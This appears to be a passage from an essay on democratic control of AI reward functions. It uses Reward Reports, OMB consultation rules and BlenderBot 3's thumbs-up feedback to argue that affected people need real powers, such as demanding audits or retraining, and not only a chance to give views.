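Both ranks run from 0 to 1. A film with ranks of 0.90 for rating and 0.20 for popularity scores 0.83, so a film with ranks of 0.85 and 0.90 scores higher, at 0.855. Gilbert and colleagues include the formula in another of their example reports, although *MovieLens* repeatedly retrains a prediction model and doesn't plan ahead. The university makes no profit from keeping the formula secret, so the example is weak evidence of what a company would accept.

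### Participation without power

An operator can ask people for their views, ignore the answers and then cite the consultation as proof of consent. OMB asks agencies what steps they took to "consult and incorporate feedback", but has no separate field for what changed as a result, so an agency could list three meetings without changing the system.

Even a direct vote may have little influence. BlenderBot 3's users could mark each message with a thumb up or down, and Meta planned to use the votes in later training. Users reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of the largest model's messages, and another program screened out feedback from people it classified as hostile. Users didn't choose how Meta would use the votes or when it would retrain the model, and people who never used the chatbot but were affected by what it told others had no vote.

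Participation has more force if people can act when the operator disagrees with them. A debtors' organisation might have the right to demand an audit, to see the policy retrained with a different penalty, or to delay a new reward until the office has answered its objections in writing. The update triggers in a Reward Report could include such a right, because Gilbert and colleagues allow for a group with the power to demand an audit. They let the operator name that group, so a law or contract would have to require the operator to do so.

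Even a powerful panel may get the reward wrong. Its members could set a low hardship penalty because they expect never to owe tax, and a debtor who lost her wages under their reward would have as much to complain about as before. She should be able to challenge the weight even though a panel chose it.
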